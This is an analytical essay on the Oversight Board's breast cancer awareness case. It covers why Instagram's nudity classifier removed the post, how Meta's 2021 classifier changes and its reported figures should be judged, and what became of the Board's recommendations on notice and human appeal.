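Little in recommendations 2 to 6 was new. Just Security's *Oversight Board's First Rulings Show Facebook's Rules Are a Mess* noted that many of the Board's proposals on notice and appeal resembled the Santa Clara Principles, minimum standards for content moderation that civil society groups had published in 2018. But Facebook now had to respond to the recommendations publicly.

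Recommendation 1 would make an error of this kind less likely, and Recommendation 4 would let a user get it corrected. Recommendation 5 is probably the most valuable of the nine, because an audit can find mistakes that nobody appeals. But a random sample would reveal little about small categories of posts. If one in every 1,000 automated removals was a permitted cancer awareness post, a random sample of 10,000 removals would contain only about ten of them. Facebook would have to sample health-related posts separately to learn much about how it treats them, and the Board did not ask for that.

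The Board added that Facebook should not carry out the first six recommendations in a way that endangered its moderators' health during the pandemic. This constrained Recommendation 4, since human appeals need human reviewers, who were still scarce. The Board was otherwise not much concerned with practicalities. Douek reported that the answer was "In a word, 'No'" when a journalist asked on a press call whether the Board had considered how difficult its recommendations would be to implement.

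### What the ruling bound Facebook to do

The binding part of the decision required Facebook to leave the picture up. Facebook had restored it almost two months earlier, and Meta's *Case on breast cancer symptoms and nudity* records that the company would take "no further action" on it.

Facebook also had to consider whether it could apply the decision to "identical content with parallel context". Monika Bickert, Facebook's vice president for content policy, explained the process in *Responding to the Oversight Board's First Decisions*, published on the day of the ruling. Her policy team would first use the Board's decision to define identical content and parallel context. The same image would qualify if posted with the same sentiment, but not if posted to make the opposite point. The operations team would then work out how to apply the decision to new posts. Bickert warned that Facebook's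 systems could not always identify posts that were similar but not identical.

For the cancer picture, this meant that other users who shared the same eight photographs to raise awareness should have been able to keep them up. A picture showing the same symptoms with other photographs, or with a title in another language, was only "similar content" in Facebook's terms, and the ruling did not require Facebook to act on such posts. Under the Charter, as quoted by CYRILLA, a database of digital rights law, the ruling was still a "highly persuasive" precedent for the Board's later decisions. CYRILLA's conclusion that the decision widened freedom of expression is therefore generous. Facebook's written rules already allowed all of these pictures, and whether its software would also leave them up depended on the Board's recommendations.

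Bickert promised to take the Board's suggestions "to heart" but said the company would need more than the allotted 30 days to analyse some of them, such as the proposal to let users appeal an AI decision to a human reviewer.

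## Why the classifier made the error, as explained in February 2021

Facebook responded to the recommendations on 25 February 2021, four weeks after the ruling. It agreed to improve its classifier, as the Board had asked in Recommendation 1, but rejected the Board's explanation of the error.

### The two explanations

The Oversight Board had written, without giving a source, that Facebook's technologies "failed to recognize the words 'Breast Cancer'" in the picture's Portuguese title. According to the Board's summary, Facebook gave a broader explanation, that the automated process had failed to determine that the post had clear "educational or medical purposes". The Board may have had a more specific answer from Facebook, or it may have inferred from the picture's removal that the software had not recognised the title.

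Facebook replied that its systems had made a mistake, "but not because they didn't recognize the words 'breast cancer'". Its model predicts whether a post breaks the rules, partly from text overlay. Facebook had seen people add "breast cancer" or "cervix cancer" to posts to confuse or evade the model, so it could not train the model to ignore everything that contained such words. It attributed the error to Instagram having very few posts about breast cancer compared with the number that broke the nudity rule, which gave the model fewer examples to learn from and might make it less accurate.

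Part of the disagreement may be about the word "recognize", which can mean transcribing the letters correctly or treating them as a sign that the picture is medical. Facebook denied that a failure to recognize the words caused the removal. That could be true even if the software misread them, as long as the words would not have changed the score. If the software transcribed the title correctly but gave it almost no weight, the Board was right in the second sense.

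The two explanations call for different fixes. If the software misread the title, improving how it read Portuguese would have prevented the removal. If awareness posts were too rare, posts in English were also at risk, and Facebook needed more examples or more human review.

### How software reads words in a picture

An image stores words as pixels, so software has to transcribe them before they can be processed as text. In 2018 Facebook did this with a system called Rosetta, which processed more than a billion public images and video frames a day from Facebook and Instagram. According to Facebook's paper *Rosetta* (2018), a simple classifier first estimates whether an image contains any text. If it probably does, a second model draws rectangles around the likely words, and a third transcribes each rectangle as a sequence of characters for other classifiers to use.

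The first classifier may miss the text, a rectangle may cut a word in half, or the last model may mistake one letter for another. Rosetta also shrank each picture to 800 pixels on its longer side, according to the system's technical paper, *Rosetta* (Borisyuk, Gordo and Sivakumar, 2018). That could make small labels, such as those under the eight photographs, hard to read. A title is usually larger, so shrinking would affect it less.

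Portuguese might matter because Rosetta could have misread the circumflex in "câncer de mama", the usual Brazilian term for breast cancer. Facebook mentioned special handling of accented letters in Spanish and German, but not in Portuguese. Still, a lost accent would probably have done little harm, because Rosetta did not need to find a word in a dictionary, and Borisyuk and colleagues considered single-character errors acceptable for many uses.

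A shortage of training data is a more serious possibility. Facebook's main transcription model was about 7% more accurate than a baseline model when trained only on computer-generated examples, and 48% more accurate when engineers added words that people had labelled. Facebook admitted that such labels were difficult to get for many languages, and that a single model for all of them risked "being mediocre for each language". Portuguese at least uses the Latin alphabet, the focus of most research on reading text. The paper gives accuracy only relative to the baseline, so outsiders cannot work out how often Rosetta misread Portuguese. Facebook may also have improved Rosetta by October 2020.

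Once the software has the letters, it still has to interpret them, and the technology for this was already good by 2020. *Preserving Integrity in Online Social Networks* (Halevy, Canton-Ferrer and colleagues, 2020), a survey by Facebook's AI researchers, reports that a language model trained on 100 languages lost only about 1.5% in accuracy, on average, compared with models for a single language. The fact that the post was in Portuguese is therefore a fairly weak explanation on its own. However, a model can understand "câncer de mama" without having learned that the phrase makes a photograph of a nipple permissible. It has to learn that from labelled posts, and Portuguese awareness posts were presumably even rarer than awareness posts in general.

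### How software combines words and picture

Halevy and colleagues describe two designs for classifying posts that contain both a picture and text. In "late fusion", separate classifiers judge the picture and the text, and a final step combines their predictions. In "early fusion", a single classifier makes one prediction from the raw picture and text together.

Late fusion is easier to build but handles subtle combinations badly. Suppose a picture classifier gives the cancer post 0.98 for nudity, and a text classifier gives the title 0.02 because the words are harmless. The final step receives only these two scores, which don't show that the title changes the meaning of the photographs. If it took the higher score, the post would come down however accurately the text classifier had analyzed the title.

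Given enough examples, an early-fusion classifier could learn that uncovered nipples are permitted when they appear with the names of symptoms. But Halevy and colleagues warn that such classifiers tend to rely too heavily on either the words or the picture. This is a real danger with nudity, because if nearly every uncovered nipple in the training data breaks the rule, a model can be very accurate while ignoring the text.

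Facebook was moving from separate classifiers to combined ones at about this time. Facebook's *Community Standards report* (2019) says that until recently one classifier had checked a photograph for nudity and another for violence, while a separate set might check the text. The company had since begun using a system called Whole Post Integrity Embeddings, which analyses the parts of a post together. Facebook's *How AI is learning to see the bigger picture* (2021) dates the launch of such a system to 2020. Neither document makes clear whether the new system enforced the nudity rule on Instagram that October. The Board called the software a classifier "trained to identify nudity in photos", which sounds like the older type, but Facebook's remark about text overlay is consistent with either type.

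Engineers partly addressed the rarity of awareness posts by training the newer system with "focal loss", a method that gives less weight to examples the model already classifies easily, so that they do not overwhelm the difficult ones. This helps a model learn more from a few awareness posts, but it cannot make up for examples that Facebook never collected.

### Evidence that would settle the dispute

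Facebook could have tested the two explanations quite easily by changing the picture and running the classifier again.

| Test | If the software misread the Portuguese title | If it had learned from too few awareness posts |
|---|---|---|
| Put the title in English | The score should fall sharply | The score should stay high |
| Repeat the title as a typed caption | The score should fall sharply | The score should stay high |
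| Erase the title | The score should hardly change | The score may change, if the model gave the words any weight |
| Check awareness pictures with English titles | The software should leave most of them up | The software should remove many of them too |

The software's transcription would also have shown whether it misread the title. Neither Facebook nor the Board published the transcription, any such test, the model's design, the picture's score, the removal threshold or the number of awareness posts in the training data.

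The indirect evidence is mixed. In its first quarterly update on the Board's recommendations, Facebook (2021) repeated its denial word for word, but the first repair it reported was a set of "keyword-based improvements". Meta's *Enabling Users to Raise Awareness for Breast Cancer* likewise describes the changes of July 2021 as better identification of breast cancer context "via text". This suggests that the software could have handled words better. However, the Oversight Board's *Breast Cancer Awareness Content* (2025) records that Meta wrongly removed awareness posts from users in Britain, Canada and the United States in late 2024, so Portuguese cannot explain all such errors.

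The software most likely gave the title too little weight, whether or not it transcribed the text correctly, because its training included very few posts in which such a title mattered. This explanation is closer to Facebook's than to the Board's. Recommendation 1 still makes sense, since better handling of text overlay would help under either explanation.

### Why rare posts fare badly

Training adjusts a classifier to make fewer or less serious errors on its training examples. If a group makes up one example in a thousand, misclassifying the whole group adds very little to the total error. Halevy and colleagues note that nudity is one of the more frequent violations, so Facebook had plenty of prohibited pictures to learn from, but it lacked examples of the permitted exceptions.

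Suppose, as an invented example, that users post 1,000,000 prohibited nude pictures and 1,000 breast cancer awareness pictures. The software removes 950,000 of the prohibited pictures and wrongly removes 600 of the awareness pictures. Of its 950,600 removals, 99.94% are correct, even though it has removed 60% of the awareness pictures.

The obvious fix, exempting every post that contains the phrase "breast cancer", could leave up many prohibited pictures for each awareness picture it saves. Suppose that all the awareness pictures contain the phrase, but so do 10,000 of the prohibited ones, because some users have learned that it confuses the software. Without the exemption, the software would remove 95% of those 10,000. With it, those 9,500 prohibited pictures stay up to save 600 awareness pictures, or about 16 for each one saved. The number would probably grow as more people heard of the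 trick.

Facebook was therefore right to reject a blanket exemption, at least if such abuse was common, but it gave no figures. With only 100 disguised pictures instead of 10,000, the exemption would seem worthwhile. The Board had asked for better detection, not an exemption.

The same numbers show how software could read the title correctly and still remove the post. Of the 11,000 pictures with the phrase, 10,000 (91%) are prohibited. A model whose only clues were an uncovered nipple and the phrase should therefore score each of these pictures 0.91. It would delete every awareness picture if the removal threshold were 0.90, but send them all to a reviewer if it were 0.95. A real model would use many other clues, but the example shows why Facebook's explanation is hard to judge without knowing the threshold.

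Human review is a compromise between exemption and removal. In the example, Facebook could send reviewers every picture that contained the phrase and that the software would otherwise have removed. They would review 10,100 pictures, about 1% of all the removals. Reviewers were scarce in October 2020, but this is a small burden, and users who added the phrase to a prohibited picture would only delay its removal.

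Facebook promised more manual review for cases where it was "not as confident about the accuracy of our automation", but a model can be confidently wrong about kinds of picture that were rare in its training data. If Facebook reserved automated removal for near-certain cases, as King and Gotimer had described, then the nudity classifier gave a near-certain score to a type of picture that Facebook later said it had few examples of. The company explained why its model might be inaccurate on such posts, but not why the score was high enough for automatic removal.

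Facebook also had some control over how rare such examples were in its training data. Its rule named breast cancer awareness as an exception, and the Pink October campaign produces new examples every year, so the company could have collected and labelled them. In its reply, Facebook promised to sample more training data. Ordinary moderation would have supplied few corrections, because an awareness post removed by software becomes a confirmed example of permitted nudity only if a reviewer looks at it. The cuts to appeals in 2020 would have made such corrections even rarer.

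### The comparison with human reviewers

Facebook defended its use of automation by saying that it typically launched automated removals only when they were "at least as accurate as content reviewers". Nick Clegg, the company's vice president for global affairs, made the same claim in *Facebook's Response to the Oversight Board's First Set of Recommendations*. Neither statement included a figure or a definition of accuracy.

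Whether human reviewers or the classifier perform better can depend entirely on the measure. Suppose human reviewers check the same invented pictures and are better than the classifier at spotting awareness posts, but miss slightly more of the prohibited ones.

| | Software | Reviewers |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited pictures removed, of 1,000,000 | 950,000 | 940,000 |
| Awareness pictures wrongly removed, of 1,000 | 600 | 50 |
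| Share of removals that are correct | 99.94% | 99.99% |
| Share of all decisions that are correct | 94.9% | 94.0% |

The software makes the correct decision more often than the reviewers do, so Facebook could truthfully say that the software had passed the test, even though it would remove twelve times as many awareness pictures. A larger share of the reviewers' removals are correct, but the difference is so small that a company might well treat the two as equal.

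Facebook's claim may therefore be true, but it offers little reassurance to people who post about breast cancer. A useful test would compare software with reviewers separately for each exception to the rule, and preferably for each language. Facebook also warned, fairly, against overrating reviewers. The figure of 50 in the table is invented, like the others.

### Independent tests of nudity classifiers

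The outside tests closest to the Brazilian case used other companies' software. For The Guardian's *'There Is No Standard'* (2023), two journalists ran hundreds of photographs through image classifiers that Google, Microsoft and Amazon sold to other businesses. The photographs showed men and women in underwear, exercising, or undergoing medical tests with partial nudity. One, released by the US National Cancer Institute, showed a clinical breast examination.

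Google's classifier gave the picture of the breast examination the highest possible rating for "raciness", meaning how sexually suggestive a picture is. Microsoft's classified it as "explicitly sexual in nature" with 82% confidence, and Amazon's labelled it "explicit nudity".

Microsoft's and Google's results are plainly wrong about a medical demonstration. Amazon's label is defensible as a description, since nudity in a medical picture is still nudity, and it becomes an error only if a platform removes the picture because of it. Amazon told the newspaper that its tool only returns labels for human moderators to evaluate and does not determine whether content is appropriate. No human evaluated the Brazilian post before Instagram removed it.

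Another of the newspaper's experiments suggests how such mistakes arise. Gianluca Mauro, one of the two journalists, photographed himself bare-chested in long trousers, and Microsoft's classifier scored the picture below 22% for raciness. The score rose to 97% when he put on a bra, and was 99% when the bra was beside him instead. The classifier had apparently learned that bras tend to appear in suggestive pictures. A nudity classifier could similarly learn that uncovered nipples tend to appear in prohibited pictures, and then fail to recognize the cases where they are allowed.

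The journalists could not estimate an error rate from one breast examination picture, and they did not report whether a title or caption would have changed the scores. Microsoft said that its initial results did not suggest that such errors affected women disproportionately. Meta declined to comment, and the journalists did not test its classifier.

*An Art-centric perspective on AI-based content moderation of nudity* (2024) is more systematic but concerns art. It compared three nudity classifiers on collections of art and counted every work marked unsafe as a false positive. All three made significantly more errors on contemporary censored art than on nudes from WikiArt, an online art collection. Some of this difference is to be expected if similar software had already removed the censored works. Still, the error rate for one kind of permitted nudity was a poor guide to the rate for another,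 which is a good reason to test medical pictures separately.

### Models that follow written rules

Newer systems might avoid the shortage of examples. A vision-language model takes an image and written instructions, so a company can describe an exception in a sentence. *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?* (2026) gives such models the community guidelines of the social network Bluesky and written definitions that distinguish explicit sexual content, sexually suggestive content and non-sexual nudity. Under these definitions, a photograph of a breast cancer symptom would count as non-sexual nudity. A platform could then add an instruction allowing health information, without first collecting thousands of awareness posts.

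*VModA* (Bao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes a moderation system of this type. The system sharpens the picture, extracts any text, enlarges the important regions and uses a vision-language model to check whether the picture breaks a written rule. The paper reports accuracy up to 54.3% higher than existing methods. It also identifies two kinds of content as particularly difficult to moderate, images combined with text and collages of several images, and the Brazilian post was both.

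The system built by Bao and colleagues mainly aims to catch disguised violations. It analyzes a picture's meaning in more depth only if the first stage finds no violation, so a medical picture wrongly flagged at that stage would not benefit. Bao and colleagues also found that vision-language models sometimes refused to assess explicit pictures because of their safety training.

A written exception also does not guarantee that a model will apply it. *RuleSafe-VL* (Lu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested ten vision-language models on 2,166 image-text combinations, using rules on nudity, dangerous behaviour and injuries drawn from the published policies of Meta, YouTube, Reddit and TikTok. Human experts decided the correct answers.

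One task was to work out how the parts of a policy relate to each other, for example whether an exception overrides a ban, as the health exception does. The best model scored 64.8 out of 100, and some models designed for safety scored below 7. Another task was to judge whether a post contained enough information for a decision or whether the answer depended on something missing, such as a medical or educational purpose. The best score was 64.5. The scoring method, Macro-F1, penalises both missed cases and false alarms. It gives rare categories the same weight as common ones, so poor results on a rare category lower the score as much as poor results on a common one.

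Lu and colleagues also tried giving the models explicit rules and guiding their reasoning on the second task, but neither consistently solved the problem. Their results date from May 2026, and newer models may do better. The two scores combine all three subjects, so they do not measure how often a model would wrongly remove a picture of breast cancer symptoms.

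## The classifier changes Meta reported, 2021 to 2023

Facebook reported two changes to its nudity software during 2021 in response to Recommendation 1. The first concerned the words in a post, and the second added a model to the existing classifier. Neither the company nor the Board published figures on the effects of these changes until 2023.

### The keyword changes and the health-context model

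In its July 2021 update, Facebook wrote that it had launched "keyword-based improvements" in the first part of the year. It did not explain how they worked or publish the terms and languages they covered. Presumably the software now looked for terms such as "breast cancer" and treated a match as a reason for caution, but not as a full exemption, which the company had ruled out. A list of English terms would not have helped the Brazilian post, and even "câncer de mama" would have helped only if the software had transcribed the title correctly.

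In the same update, Facebook announced a second model, still in development, to predict whether a post was "not only nudity, but also related to a health context". Facebook expected it to make the system more precise and planned to launch it by the end of September. Meta (2021) confirmed in November that the model had launched in the third quarter. It marked the recommendation "complete" and said there would be no further updates. That label also covered the Board's separate request for internal audits.

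Meta wrote that its systems were now "better at leaving up" health-related nudity, but gave no measurement. In the same document, it said it uses "quantitative analysis and research" to find out whether a new feature will be effective before building or launching it. If it did so here, it had some evidence in 2021 that it did not publish.

On its page about the recommendation's impact, Meta later described better detection of breast cancer context "via text", deployed on Instagram in July 2021. It is unclear which change this was. The description fits the keyword changes, but a report published that month described them as launched "in the first part of this year", which is unlikely to mean July. The date fits the health-context model better, but the page does not mention that model.

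According to the Oversight Board's *Q1 2023 Transparency Report* (2023), Meta improved its detection of text overlay and deployed a health content classifier for "image-based content", and both had been in place since July 2021. The Board's summary decision *Educational posts about ovulation* (2023) also distinguishes a new image-based classifier from an enhancement to an existing text-overlay classifier.

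Meta probably made only two changes. If so, the text detection on Meta's page is the keyword work, the image-based classifier is the health-context model, and both were running around July 2021. The July text change could also have been a third step, but Meta did not list one in November when it described its work on the recommendation.

### How a second model sends a post to a reviewer

A second score lets the system distinguish between pictures with the same nudity score. Suppose the removal threshold is 0.95, and a pornographic picture and a breast cancer picture both score 0.97 for nudity. The old system, which uses only the nudity score, deletes both. The new model then estimates how likely each picture is to concern health, and gives the pornographic one 0.02 and the cancer one 0.60.

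Meta could now add a condition for pictures that score above 0.95 for nudity. The software would delete such a picture only if its health score was below 0.30, and would otherwise send it to human review. A pornographic picture would still come down immediately, while a breast cancer picture would wait for a person to apply the health exception. These numbers are invented, because Meta has not published its actual rule.

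The health threshold can be quite low because wrongly detecting a health context in a pornographic picture only takes a little of a reviewer's time and keeps the picture up somewhat longer. The company could also leave a picture up without review if its health score were very high, but then people could keep pornography up by imitating medical posts.

A separate model may also be less affected by the shortage of examples that Facebook had blamed for the original error. Engineers can train it to recognize health posts using diagrams, mastectomy photographs and screening advice, many of which contain no prohibited nudity, and can give it roughly equal numbers of health and non-health examples. Facebook did not describe how it trained the model, so this is only a reason to expect an improvement.

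Keywords help when a post has a readable title or caption, while an image-based model can help when the words are missing, misspelt or in a language the keyword list does not cover. The Brazilian picture had both a title and an unusual layout of eight labelled photographs, so either change might have sent it to a reviewer. Neither Meta nor the Board has published the result of running the picture through the updated system, which would have been an easy test.

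### The figures of 2,500, 1,000 and 3,500

In its May 2023 quarterly update, Meta (2023) admitted that it had previously had "no system for measuring" the Board's influence on the company. It had started a pilot programme to do so, and had given the Board its first metric in April. This was probably a figure for the text changes, which contributed to Instagram sending 2,500 more posts to human review between 25 February and 27 March 2023. Instagram would previously have removed these posts.

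Between 21 March and 18 April 2023, the health content classifier contributed to another 1,000 posts going to review. Meta's impact page gives the first figure but not this one. In its report for the first quarter of 2023, the Oversight Board matched each figure to a change. Both figures cover only Instagram, although the nudity rule and its health exception also apply on Facebook.

The Oversight Board's *2023 Annual Report* (2024) adds the two figures together and credits Meta's classifiers with preventing the automated removal of 3,500 breast cancer posts "over two 30-day periods". The second period was actually 28 days, and the two periods overlap from 21 to 27 March.

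Posts that both changes flagged that week could have been counted twice. At their average rates, the text changes would have sent about 580 posts to review that week and the health classifier about 250. Even if all 250 were also among the 580, the combined total would still be about 3,250, so the overlap is a fairly minor problem.

The addition is more misleading about the rate. "Two 30-day periods" suggests about 1,750 posts a month, but the two changes were operating at the same time. If they mostly caught different posts and their rates were steady, together they sent about 3,500 posts to review every month. In the ovulation decision, the Oversight Board gave the 3,500 as the total "over 30 days in 2023", which contradicts the dates of the two periods but may be closer to the true monthly rate.

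The Oversight Board later described the smaller figure differently. In a 2025 decision about 15 wrongly removed awareness posts, it cited only the 1,000 posts and attributed them to Meta's implementation as a whole. If that description is right, both figures could describe the same combined system, and the number of posts sent for review would have fallen from about 83 a day to 36 within weeks. The 2023 quarterly report is the better guide because it is more specific and dates from when Meta supplied the data, but Meta could easily clarify which description is right.

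### What the figures do not measure

Meta could work out what Instagram "would have previously" done by counting the posts whose nudity scores were high enough for automated removal but which the new signals sent to a reviewer instead. The figures are therefore decent evidence that the changes were working in some form. Users also benefited, because a person looked at these posts before Instagram took any action.

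Meta did not publish what the reviewers decided. Some of the 3,500 posts were presumably prohibited pictures with cancer-related words added, which reviewers would have been right to remove. Reviewers may also have wrongly removed some genuine awareness posts. The number of posts that stayed up could be close to 3,500 or a small fraction of that.

The Board came to claim more than the data supported. The statement that the classifiers prevented automated removals is accurate, because a removal by a reviewer is not automated. The Oversight Board's *2023 Annual Report Shows Board’s Impact on Meta* (2024) adds that this "is protecting important content from breast cancer patients and campaigners". The classifiers very probably protected some of this content, but nobody outside Meta can tell how much.

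Meta also did not publish the total number of breast cancer awareness posts, or the share that it wrongly removed before and after the changes. The Oversight Board acknowledged part of this problem in its *Annual Report 2022* (2023), conceding that it was "challenging to contextualize 2,500 pieces of content without a denominator", but still concluded that Meta had "successfully reduced over-enforcement". The Board is probably right that over-enforcement fell, since reviewers must have left up at least some of the posts, but the size of the reduction is unclear. Two hypothetical months, both consistent with the published figure of 2,500, show how much it could vary.

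| | Large improvement | Negligible improvement |
|---|---|---|
| Permitted awareness posts in the month | 5,000 | 50,000 |
| Number the old system would have removed | 3,000 (60%) | 30,000 (60%) |
| All posts that the changes send to review | 2,500 | 2,500 |
| Awareness posts among those 2,500 | 2,400 | 500 |
| Awareness posts that reviewers leave up | 2,300 | 400 |
| Awareness posts that Instagram still removes | 700 (14%) | 29,600 (59%) |

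The changes have nearly solved the problem in the first month but made almost no difference in the second. The second month is a deliberately extreme example, but it is consistent with everything Meta has published.

The two periods are also poorly timed, because both fall between February and April, well away from the Pink October campaign, when users post the most awareness pictures. In October, the changes may have helped far more posts, but the software may also have made far more mistakes.

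### What a sufficient measurement would contain

Meta would first need a sample of posts containing health-related nudity. Trained reviewers would decide which of them the health exception permits, without seeing the original outcome. Because such posts are rare, Meta would have to search for them specifically, including among posts its health classifier had missed, so that the sample didn't leave out the classifier's mistakes.

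Meta would then record the final outcome for each permitted post, including any decision by a reviewer or on appeal. To measure the effect of the changes, it could run the 2021 version of the system silently on the same posts and record what it would have done. This would give two rates of wrongful removal for the same posts, one with the changes and one without. It would be better than comparing 2020 with 2023, because staffing and users' habits also changed in those years.

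A complete assessment would also report the drawbacks, mainly the reviewers' time and any prohibited nudity that stayed up longer while awaiting review. It would include an October and give separate results for Portuguese and other major languages. Someone outside Meta would check a sample of the labels and the calculations. This would not have been unusual, since in 2021 Meta was already planning an external audit of its general enforcement report.

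The Board had tried something closer to this in another case. After Meta agreed to allow an Iranian protest slogan, "Marg bar Khamenei" ("Death to Khamenei"), the Board compared how often a fixed set of public pages, groups and Instagram accounts used the phrase before and after the change. Use rose by nearly 30%, and the Board judged Meta's new policy highly likely to be the cause. Events in Iran could also have affected its use, so the test was not conclusive. But it had a baseline, and the Board did the analysis itself, whereas it relied on Meta's count for breast cancer posts.

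A similar test would have been harder for breast cancer posts, because an ordinary keyword search cannot find text inside pictures, where much of the relevant text appears. The Board was also short of data. It says it spent eight months trying to get access to CrowdTangle, Meta's tool for tracking public posts, before the company granted it in 2022. Later that year Meta hired a data scientist to help validate its implementation of the recommendations, which is useful but not an outside check.

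In May 2023, Meta gave two reasons for publishing so little: every recommendation needs its own metric, and validating the data is "complex and extensive". In November, Meta (2023) added that it had to consider users' privacy and its legal obligations, and that the scale and speed of its services made it hard to confirm figures to the standard publication required.

These are reasonable objections to producing detailed statistics for all of the Board's recommendations, which numbered 243 by September 2023, but they are much weaker here. Meta had already counted the posts it sent to review, and it must have recorded the reviewers' decisions to carry them out. Publishing the share that stayed up would have required little more work, and a single percentage would not have endangered anyone's privacy.

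### Review in place of removal

In Recommendation 1, the Board asked Facebook to ensure that awareness posts were "not wrongly flagged for review". As evidence of success, Meta reported that thousands more posts went to review, which, taken literally, is an increase in what the Board wanted to prevent.

Facebook had addressed this in its original reply. It wanted to avoid wrongly flagging posts for review or removal, but its priority was to stop the software from wrongly removing them, because a person still assesses a post in the review queue "before any action is taken". That priority was sensible, because the Brazilian user's complaint was that Instagram had deleted the picture, and a short wait in a queue would have done the user little or no harm if the reviewer had then applied the health exception correctly.

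The Board's wording was probably imprecise. Software had removed the post without first sending it to a reviewer, so the Board is unlikely to have wanted only fewer human reviews. Meta now describes the aim as ensuring that such posts "are not removed", which fits the case better than the original text. The Board has not objected, and its 2022 report said Meta's implementation "followed our framing closely", although Meta kept to the purpose of the recommendation rather than its wording.

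The Board's literal request for better detection still had some value, because reviewers make mistakes too, and every unnecessary review gives them another chance to remove a permitted post. A classifier that could confidently recognise a picture of breast cancer symptoms would leave it up without sending it to a reviewer. Meta has not published how many awareness posts its systems now leave up, so the effect of this part of the recommendation remains largely unmeasured.

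The Board nevertheless gave Recommendation 1 its highest rating, "implementation demonstrated through published information", which it uses when Meta has given it enough data to confirm that the company did what the Board asked. A lower rating applies when Meta reports having done the work but publishes nothing to prove it. By May 2024, 45 of the Board's 266 recommendations had the highest rating and 42 had the lower one.

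The Board has repeated the rating in several summary decisions about health posts that Meta wrongly removed after the changes, including *Testicular Cancer Self-Check Infographics* (2025). In that decision, the Board acknowledged that "enforcement errors may still occur" despite the improvements Meta had reported, and encouraged Meta to keep improving.

The rating is defensible if implementation means that Meta changed its software broadly as the Board had asked. The 2023 figures are evidence that it did, and without them the Board would presumably have left the recommendation in the lower category, even though Meta had called it complete in November 2021. But the Board asked for an improvement that would "ensure" awareness posts were not wrongly flagged, and the number of posts sent to review doesn't show whether Meta achieved that. A separate rating for results would have let the Board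 credit Meta's work without implying that it had succeeded.

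## What became of the demands for notice, human appeal and audit, 2021 to 2026

On 25 February 2021, Facebook responded to the Board's nine recommendations but treated them as six. It committed to act on three and said it was still assessing the feasibility of the other three. Some merging was reasonable, because Recommendations 7 to 9 all concerned Instagram's rulebook, but the list of six, which is still on Meta's page about the case, also left out several things the Board had asked for.

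The list omits the internal audit (Recommendation 5) and the correction to the short version of Instagram's Community Guidelines (Recommendation 7). It restates Recommendation 2, that Facebook tell users which specific rule they had broken, as a request to be clear about how the two rulebooks related. It also leaves out the second half of Recommendation 4, on child sexual exploitation and non-consensual intimate images, which Facebook's reply did not address.

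The commitments covered the classifier, the Instagram rules and the relationship between the rulebooks. The requests still under assessment were for notice of automation, appeals to a human and figures on automated removals. These measures would have given users and the public some check on the software.

The new numbering also makes Meta's progress hard to follow. In Meta's updates, "Recommendation 5" is the Board's Recommendation 3, which asks Meta to tell users about automation, so a reader looking there for the audit will not find it.

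### Telling users that software made the decision

Facebook worried that telling users about automation would confuse them. Its earlier research had found that people perceived human and automated review differently, and it did not want a notice to imply that reviewers were always right. Many removals also involve both people and software. For example, a reviewer may remove one picture, and software then finds and removes identical copies.

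These difficulties are real, but they are mostly reasons to word the notice carefully. The Board had asked Facebook to tell users when automation was used and to explain in accessible terms what that meant. Facebook could have worded the notice differently for copies of a picture that a reviewer had already removed.

By July 2021 Facebook was running a test on its main platform, but not on Instagram, in which it told users whether technology or a reviewer had made the decision about their post. Facebook wanted to know whether these users better understood who had removed their post. It was also watching for "a potential rise in recidivism and appeals rates", with recidivism meaning that users broke the rules again.

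A rise in appeals is hard to interpret. It takes up reviewers' time, but one purpose of the notice is to prompt people to appeal when software has missed the context. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 users appeal without the notice and 20 win, while 150 appeal with it and 40 win. Appeals rise by half, but the company corrects twice as many mistakes, and a larger share of appeals succeed. Facebook did not say whether it would measure how many appeals succeeded.

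The company expected to finish its analysis by the end of September 2021. In November, Meta reported no substantive progress and moved the date to the end of the year. In its May update, Meta (2022) wrote that it had run an experiment in the last quarter of 2021 and would now launch the message in some parts of the world, but it gave no results. Its next three updates gave none either. In March 2022, Meta staff had briefed a working group of the Board on experiments with more specific user messages, including their results, so the Board may know more than the public.

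The launch began in France. According to Meta's August update (2022), the French notices stated whether a removal resulted from human review or automation. Meta added that the launch had prompted its leaders to discuss how to define automated review. Facebook had started testing a notice that depended on that definition over a year earlier.

In February 2023, Meta (2023) announced that it had completed the global rollout on Facebook. It marked the recommendation complete and said there would be no further updates, although the same entry described the rollout on Instagram, where the case arose, as "currently underway".

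The Oversight Board has been more cautious. In one of its undated ratings tables, it lists the request only as "Progress reported". In others, it notes that Meta reported implementing the request but published no proof.

The Oversight Board gives that second rating in the table that also lists Meta's numbering. Its table with the lower rating is probably earlier.

Some users received no notice at all. Meta's *Increasing Transparency through User Notifications* (2025) gives figures for removals that were eligible for notice, which exclude spam, phishing and some security matters. In the first quarter of 2024, a year after Meta had declared the request complete, it removed over 161 million eligible posts on Instagram and notified the users in just over 79% of cases, leaving roughly 34 million removals without notice. A year later the rate was above 95%, with about 8 million removals still lacking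 notice. On Facebook the rate rose from 81% to 90% over the same period.

This is a large improvement, but the figures count every notice that arrived, whether or not it mentioned automation, so they do not show how many users learned that software had removed their post.

Recommendation 3 also asked for an accessible description of what automation means. In a later opinion, the Board asked Meta to explain how it sets the confidence scores at which software ignores a post, queues it for review or removes it. Meta declared this complete in February 2025, after revising several of its public pages. In its summary of the revisions, Meta mentioned only the thresholds for acting against accounts, not posts, and a user who learns that software removed a post still cannot find out what score was required.

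### Naming the specific rule

In its February 2021 reply, Facebook admitted that the Instagram notice sent to the Brazilian user had not mentioned the health exception, although the equivalent notice on its main platform would have.

Adding that sentence to every nudity notice would not have required a better classifier, because the software would not have had to detect whether a post concerned health. The user could have read the exception and cited it in an appeal.

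Facebook merged Recommendation 2 with similar requests from other cases and concentrated on hate speech. By July 2021 it had added a classifier that predicted the kind of hate speech in a post, such as slurs or dehumanisation, and its notices to English-speaking Facebook users reflected that prediction. It argued that such detail was impractical for most rules because reviewers did not always record which line of a policy a post had broken, and the company could not feasibly build a separate AI system for every line.

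In August 2022 Meta announced notices that named the policy a post had broken, such as its bullying policy. It was wary of giving more detail because a specific but wrong explanation could be worse for users than a broad, correct one. That concern is fair when Meta would have to guess which line of a policy a post has broken, but it does not justify leaving out the policy's main exceptions, which are the same for everybody.

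Meta closed the request in November 2022. It expected the notices to cover the vast majority of violation types on Facebook by the end of the year, and planned to extend them to Instagram in 2023. It is unclear how much this added for nudity, since Facebook had already claimed in February 2021 that its Instagram notices distinguished between adult nudity and hate speech. The Board rates the request as partly implemented. That seems right, because the Board had asked for notices to name the specific rule within a Community Standard, and Meta agreed only to name the Standard.

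### The two rulebooks

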